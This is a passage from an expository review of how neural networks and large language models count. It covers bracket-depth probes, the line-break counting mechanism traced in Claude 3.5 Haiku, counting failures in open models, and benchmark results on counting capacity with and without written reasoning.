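Sharma and colleagues conclude that the networks encode depth but don't use it for prediction. The experiment is too weak to show that, because the probes were applied to the output of the last layer, after attention has located the bracket. When the researchers instead took the directions their probes had found and removed them from the queries and keys, attention to the right bracket fell by 78 to 89 percentage points. This suggests that attention depends on some of that information. However, they removed at least 8 of 64 dimensions and report no comparison with removing random dimensions for this test.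 In another test, removing 8 random dimensions cut accuracy by 48.5 points.

These networks come closest to using a stack. They reliably look up the item that would be on top, but they find it by searching the string, as in Yao and colleagues' construction. Their attention patterns are consistent, while those in the myopic-methods study varied, perhaps because its task was much smaller. In that study's proof, uniform attention requires a final network whose width grows with the square of the product of the number of bracket types and the maximum depth. This square is 625 times as large for 20 types and depth 10 as for 2 types and depth 4, so looking up a single bracket may be much easier to learn on the larger task. Even on that task, one of Sharma and colleagues' networks learned to do the lookup in its first layer instead of its second, with about the same accuracy.

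## How large language models count

Unlike most of the networks described so far, which were trained only on counting or brackets, a large language model is trained on text of every kind, so it learns to count only where counting helps it predict the next token. Counting helps it predict line breaks, for example, because many emails, code comments and scanned documents break their lines at a fixed width. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) traced how Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts these breaks.

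### Where to break a line

Gurnee and colleagues give the example of a text whose lines are at most 50 characters long. The last line so far is "element with atomic number 13, also called", which has 42 characters. The next word, "aluminum", and the space before it would bring the line to 51, so the model should predict a line break. If the atomic number is 50 instead, the next word is "tin", which fits because it brings the line to only 46 characters.

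A person can see how much room is left on a line, but the model receives only a list of numbers, one for each token. To predict the line break, it needs the length of every token on the line, the total so far, the line width, the room remaining and the length of the next word. The text doesn't state the width, so the model has to infer it from earlier lines.

To test this, Gurnee and colleagues rewrapped ordinary prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters. At every width, Haiku predicted the line breaks in the right places with high probability by the third line.

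### A count on a curve

A linear probe on the activations after layer 1 recovered the number of characters since the last line break almost perfectly (R² = 0.985). When Gurnee and colleagues averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150, the averages lay on a curve that twists through several dimensions, whereas an LSTM's memory cell can track a count with a single quantity that rises steadily. Six dimensions captured 95% of the variation.

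A curve suits this many values because all the counts can have a similar size and still point in different directions. The oscillating networks of 1995, by contrast, had to represent higher counts with ever smaller displacements. A straight line would work badly because neighbouring counts must be far enough apart to stand out from noise, so 150 would have to lie about 150 times as far from zero as 1, and layer normalization would then rescale them all to a similar size. Giving each count its own dimension would avoid this problem but would need 150 dimensions.

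The shape may result from packing many values into little space. Gurnee and colleagues simulated 100 points on a six-dimensional sphere, where each point attracted its nearest neighbours and repelled the rest. The points settled into a similar rippled curve.

The model's character count is approximate. Ten features (directions in the activations, identified by a separate network) each respond to a range of counts. One is active from about 35 to 55 characters, for example, and another from 45 to 65. The ranges get wider as the count rises. Probes trained to predict the exact count from the activations after layer 1 had a typical error of about five characters.

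### From token lengths to a total

Each token's embedding already encodes its length in characters. Five attention heads in the first layer then roughly estimate the number of characters in the line so far. For the first few tokens of a line, each head attends to the last line break, which acts as an attention sink. After that, the head spreads its attention over a limited number of recent tokens.

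Whether a head still attends to the line break shows roughly how many tokens have passed since it, and tokens in this text average about four characters. Suppose a head attends only to the line break for the first 5 tokens and then spreads its attention over as many as 10 tokens. Near the start of the line, it contributes an estimate of about 20 characters. Once the head stops attending to the line break, at least 15 tokens have passed, and its estimate is about 60 characters. The head also corrects for tokens that are longer or shorter than average.

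The heads switch at different places, so their sum is more precise than any one of them. In the first layer, each head's output varies along an almost straight line, and the curve appears only when the outputs are added. The five heads together predict the count with an R² of 0.93, which rises to 0.97 with 11 heads from the first two layers. This method differs from the uniform attention that C-RASP assumes, because the heads can restart at each line break.

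### Comparing the count with the line width

At each line-break token, the model represents the width of the preceding line on a similar curve. "Boundary heads" later compare this width with the current count by rotating one curve relative to the other.

For example, suppose the model stored each number as an angle on a circle, at 2 degrees per character. A width of 50 would be at 100 degrees and a count of 42 at 84 degrees. If an attention head rotates the count by 10 degrees, to 94, the attention score is the cosine of the remaining 6-degree difference, or 0.995. At a count of 20, the difference would be 50 degrees and the score 0.64. The score is highest when exactly five characters remain, whatever the line width. If the count and width were single numbers instead, a head could only multiply them, and the product would keep rising with the count rather than peak near the limit. Yao and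 colleagues' hand-built bracket transformer matched depths by angle in much the same way.

A single boundary head can't precisely measure how many characters are left on the line. Gurnee and colleagues found one whose output is similar for 5 and 17 remaining characters. The model therefore uses sets of about three heads, each with a different rotation, whose combined output distinguishes the two cases.

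In its late layers, the model represents the space left on the line and the length of the next word in almost perpendicular directions, so a single flat boundary can separate the words that fit from those that don't. On real text, this boundary ranked a random position with a line break above a random position without one 91% of the time. Some errors came from the model's uncertainty about the next word.

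### Changing the count inside the model

To test whether the model uses the curve, Gurnee and colleagues removed the dimensions that hold the count in one early layer. This greatly increased the model's loss only where the next token was a line break.

They then replaced the count with another value. If a is the original activation, and μ₄₂ and μ_c are the average activations for counts of 42 and c, the new activation is

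a − μ₄₂ + μ_c

They made this change in three early layers at the last token of the aluminum example, and adjusted the token before it to match. Changing only the six dimensions of the curve altered whether the model predicted a line break. A similar replacement worked for the number of characters remaining. These tests are more specific than Singh's removal of depth from a bracket transformer, because the researchers gave the model a particular wrong count and checked that its prediction changed accordingly.

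The mechanism also led to a prediction about misleading inputs. Heads that normally attend to the previous line break sometimes attend to "@@" instead. This pair of symbols marks the start of a changed section in the output of git, a program that tracks changes to code, so it can be a sensible place to restart a count. When Gurnee and colleagues inserted "@@" into the aluminum example without changing the line's length, the heads attended to it and the model no longer reliably predicted the line break.

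They tried 180 pairs of characters in the same places. Most lowered the probability of a line break somewhat from the original 0.79 but left it as the top prediction. A few had a large effect, including ">>", "}}" and "||", which also occur mostly in code or as separators. Pairs that drew more attention away from the line breaks tended to disrupt the prediction more.

Gurnee and colleagues did not establish how the model combines the widths of several earlier lines or how it handles a next word made of several tokens. They also report that their first attempt, which used only probes and activation replacement, made little progress because they were looking for the wrong quantities. They learned from features found without a prior hypothesis that the model kept the count and the line width separate.

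### The same task in open models

T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) repeated part of the study on models with public weights, using 1,000 documents wrapped at 150 characters.

| Model | Line breaks predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| GPT-2, four sizes | 12–20% |
| Pythia, 160 million weights | 36% |
| Pythia, 410 million weights | 64% |
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion weights or more | 61–68% |
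| Gemma 2 | 71–78% |

Pythia with 410 million weights scored 64%, while the largest GPT-2, which has more than three times as many weights, scored 20%. T-Tech suggests that training data matter more than size, since a model can learn this skill only from text with fixed line widths.

The better models also represented position in the line along a smooth curve that lay mostly within three dimensions. Probes recovered the position best in layers 3 to 6 in most models, somewhat later than in Haiku. In the strongest models, the curve made about one full turn every 155 characters, close to the line width. This match may come partly from the method, because principal components, the directions in which data vary most, tend to form waves that fit the length of any smoothly changing series.

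The reproduction supports the curved representation but not the rest of the mechanism. T-Tech used only one line width and did not intervene on the activations, so its results don't show whether open models compare a count with a width as Haiku does.

### What tokens and vector size hide

Counting on request is a different task, because the model must report a total it may never have needed for predicting text. The best-known example is asking how many times the letter r occurs in "strawberry". A tokenizer might split the word into "str", "aw" and "berry" and pass the model three numbers. Those numbers don't show that the first token contains one r and the last contains two, so the model has to learn each token's spelling from other text, such as pages that spell words out.

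Models from around 2024 became notorious for getting this question wrong. Tokenization makes it harder, but a model can still learn the answer indirectly, as Haiku learned the length of its tokens. Smaller models can count the letters correctly and still give the wrong answer. *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (Venkatesh, 2026) cites work by Datta and colleagues on Llama and Qwen models, in which early layers encoded the correct number of letters and later layers suppressed it.

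The size of the internal representation also limits counting in one pass (without written intermediate steps). Yehudai, Kaplan and colleagues analysed this limit in *When can transformers count to n?* (2024), for the task of reporting how often a given symbol occurs. If each position's list of activations has at least as many numbers as there are different symbols, each symbol can have its own place in the list. Uniform attention over "a b a c" then gives 1/2 for a, 1/4 for b and 1/4 for c, and multiplying by the length, 4, recovers the counts 2, 1 and 1.

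If a vector has fewer numbers than there are symbols, the symbols' directions have to overlap, and their counts interfere. If the directions for *a* and *b* overlap by 0.1, thirty b's add 3 to the apparent number of a's. An attention head can avoid this by attending only to copies of the right symbol, but the network then has to recover a count c from a share of attention such as 1/c. The shares for 100 and 101 differ by about 0.0001, and distinguishing consecutive counts takes a larger network as the counts grow.

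### The right count inside and the wrong answer outside

Venkatesh prompted five small models, with 1 to 7 billion weights, to count how many times "apple" occurs in a list that repeats the word ten times, separated by spaces. Two Qwen2.5 models gave the right answer, a third gave 8, and two Llama 3.2 models gave 8 and 14. Linear probes could still recover the length of the list from the activations of every model that failed. In the smallest Llama, the probes' R² was above 0.99 in every layer after the first step.

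In each failing model, Venkatesh traced the wrong answers to one of the small networks that follow attention, 85% to 93% of the way through the model. In the smallest Llama, the leading answer was 12 before this network and 8 after it. Setting the network's output to zero sometimes changed the answer but never corrected it. In the larger Llama, separating the words with commas instead of spaces produced the right answer.

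The paper describes this as overwriting a correct count, but its measurements support a weaker claim. For lists of 8, 9, 10, 12 and 15 words alike, the smallest Llama already favoured 12 before the late network acted, so it was not about to give the right answer. The probes were also trained on only 13 prompts, in which every extra apple made the prompt longer, so they may have detected the prompt's length rather than the number of apples. Consistent with this, one of the Qwen models that had counted ten apples correctly still answered 10 when one of the ten words was "banana".

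*List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* (Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues, 2026) tested larger open models on lists of 3 to 15 different words. Every model saw the same 1,300 prompts, but they made different kinds of mistakes. The table shows five of the seven models.

| Model | Accuracy, common words | Accuracy, random strings | Typical mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 72 billion weights | 86% | 93% | too high |
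| Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 70% | 92% | an odd number becomes a nearby even one |
| Gemma 2, 27 billion | 38% | 46% | an odd number becomes a nearby even one |
| OLMo 2, 32 billion | 30% | 45% | a few middle-sized numbers |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 43% | 54% | too low |

The second Qwen model correctly counted every list of ten common words but only 5% of lists of 11, for which it tended to answer 12. Every model counted random strings more accurately than common words, even though the strings take about four times as many tokens per item. So splitting items into more tokens did not make counting harder here, although random strings are also easier to tell apart.

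When the models were wrong, probes still recovered the true count 85% to 96% of the time. Ait Hou and colleagues then tried to correct the answers by reversing and halving the output of one late network. This fixed 20% to 25% of the mistakes on odd lengths in two Qwen models but only 5.5% in Gemma, which made the same kind of mistake. Even in Qwen, the change made 182 correct answers wrong and fixed only 84. The same mistake can evidently have different causes, so a late network that Venkatesh found in one model may not explain errors in another.

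All the models in these two studies are small or date from 2024 and early 2025, so the results don't show what the best current models can do. The failures also depended on the models answering immediately. When Ait Hou and colleagues told three of the models to list the items first, their accuracy rose to between 97% and 100%.

### Counting up to a boundary

Dai and Fan (2026), in *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models*, tested much stronger models on a harder version of the task. They asked 205 models to count the a's in the sequence "a, a, a, …" at every length from 1 upwards. The models could not run code or use other tools. A model's counting capacity is the length up to which it gives the exact answer more often than not.

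The median capacity was 50 and the highest was 627. Accuracy stayed near 100% and then fell from 80% to 20% over a range equal to about a tenth of the capacity. Many models can run with or without written reasoning, which is intermediate text they generate before answering.

| Model | Without written reasoning | With written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 580 | 627 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 618 | 622 |
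| Claude Opus 5 | 179 | 132 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 92 | 89 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 445 | 404 |
| GPT-5.4 | 208 | 174 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94 | 96 |

Claude Fable 5 reached 317 and Gemini 3.7 Flash reached 352. Repeated tests of one model can differ by 20% to 30%, so the small differences in the table mean little. The fall from Opus 4.6 to Opus 5 is far larger, and newer, generally more capable models don't always count further. The study tested the models that came just before the strongest ones of late 2026, so it doesn't include Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6 or Gemini 4.

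The errors suggest that some models track different parts of a count separately. Of the 47 answers that Gemini 3.7 Flash got wrong past its boundary, 32 were exactly 100 too low. When asked for only the last digit, it was right in 233 of 240 tests on sequences of up to 479 items. Small changes to the text also affected counting. Claude Sonnet 5 counted 89 a's separated by commas but only 19 separated by section signs (§).

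Dai and Fan looked for a representation of the count inside six open models with 20 to 120 billion weights. To separate the count from the length of the text, they mixed the target symbol with others. They found that the models represented count and length along nearly perpendicular directions, which answers, for these models, the objection that a probe might only be detecting length.

They then shifted the count at every item's position, halfway through the network. In three of the six models, the answer moved by 0.2 to 0.5 for each unit of the shift. Changing the count only at the last token had almost no effect. In another test, they replaced the activations of the last 8 to 12 items with those from a sequence of a different length and let the sequence continue. The smallest model continued counting from exactly the other sequence's total in 10 of 13 cases, and two other models did so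 in 9 of 20 and 7 of 18 cases.

This is good evidence that these models build up the count from item to item and don't just measure the whole sequence at the end. The failures also differ from those in the two studies of short lists, where a model can lose a good count on the way to the output but the true count remained easy to read. On long sequences, the count itself gets worse as well. Beyond a model's capacity, readings from Dai and Fan's probes in early layers still rose with the true count, but usually at only 30% to 50% of the rate below capacity. In the last layer, the reading fell as the true count rose, and no layer held the exact number.

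### Written reasoning as an external counter

Written reasoning gives a model somewhere to keep intermediate results, which should help with long counts. In *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations*, Shan, Hu and colleagues (2026) hid 1 to 20 records about different cities in passages of 1,000 to 20,000 tokens and asked open models to count them. Across 12 pairs of models with and without reasoning, reasoning raised accuracy by 28 to 63 percentage points. Without reasoning, median accuracy fell from 100% with three records to 30% with ten and 0% with twenty, even in the shortest passages.

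The attention patterns explain much of the difference. When a model answers at once, it has to gather all the records in one step, so its attention heads spread over many of them. When a model reasons, it writes the records down one by one, and before each one, certain heads attend mainly to the next record in the passage. When Shan and colleagues disabled these heads in Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, both models got every count wrong that they had previously got right.

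The models also kept track of their place internally, even when they didn't number the list. The researchers copied the activations from one item in the written list to the item before it. Qwen then skipped a record in 24 of 30 trials and Gemma in 21 of 30, as if they had already written it. The final answer depended on the written list, not the passage. Blanking out the activations for the list cut Qwen's accuracy from 97% to 1%, while blanking out those for the original records had no effect.

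Each step can still go wrong. If a model has a 2% chance of missing each record, it counts 5 records correctly about 90% of the time but 20 records only about 67% of the time. Longer passages also make each step less reliable, which fits the lower scores Shan and colleagues measured when many records were spread over a long text.

Dai and Fan found no such benefit for identical items. Across 77 models tested with and without reasoning, reasoning did not change the median capacity, although it used 224 times as many tokens in the median case. They attribute this to the items being identical. After writing "Paris", a model can find Paris in the passage and continue from there, but writing "a" for the fortieth time doesn't help it find the fortieth *a*.

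The reasoning text partly supports this. Dai and Fan examined 697 wrong answers and found that in 434 of them the final number didn't follow from the visible reasoning. In other cases, the model wrote out its own copy of the sequence and counted that instead. In one case, it continued to 1,000 before writing that it still had to count the actual string.

Claude Sonnet 5 copied the sequence exactly up to 448 items, five times its counting capacity, so it might be able to count further by numbering each item as it copies. Dai and Fan tried few changes to the instructions and did not report testing this one, so the lack of improvement with reasoning may partly reflect how the models used it.

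### Brackets and code

BIG-bench, a large collection of language-model tests from 2022, included bracket completion. Models of that time often failed it, but those scores are now only of historical interest. Two of Dai and Fan's tasks require similar operations, though none of their tasks used brackets. In one, the model applied a list of additions and subtractions in order, which is also how one tracks depth in Dyck-1. In the other, it followed the rules of a machine with four states, enough to track depth in strings that nest no more than three deep.

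When they wrote out their reasoning, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra were mostly right at 320 steps, the longest tested, on both the four-state machine and the additions. Gemini 3.7 Flash was too on the four-state machine, but only up to 276 steps on the additions. This suggests that such models can complete long bracket strings if they write down the depth, or the list of open brackets, as they go. Long runs of the same bracket would probably be harder, for the same reason as long runs of the same letter.

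A model that can run code can avoid the limit, because a one-line program counts correctly at any length, but the model still has to get the right text into the program. In Dai and Fan's copying test, the models had to pass the sequence to a tool, and Gemini 3.7 Flash copied sequences of up to 420 items exactly. Beyond their limits, Gemini left out blocks of 50 to 200 items and Claude Sonnet 5 added as many as 475. A program given one of those faulty copies would return the wrong total. If the program reads the original file instead, the model doesn't need to copy or count the items.
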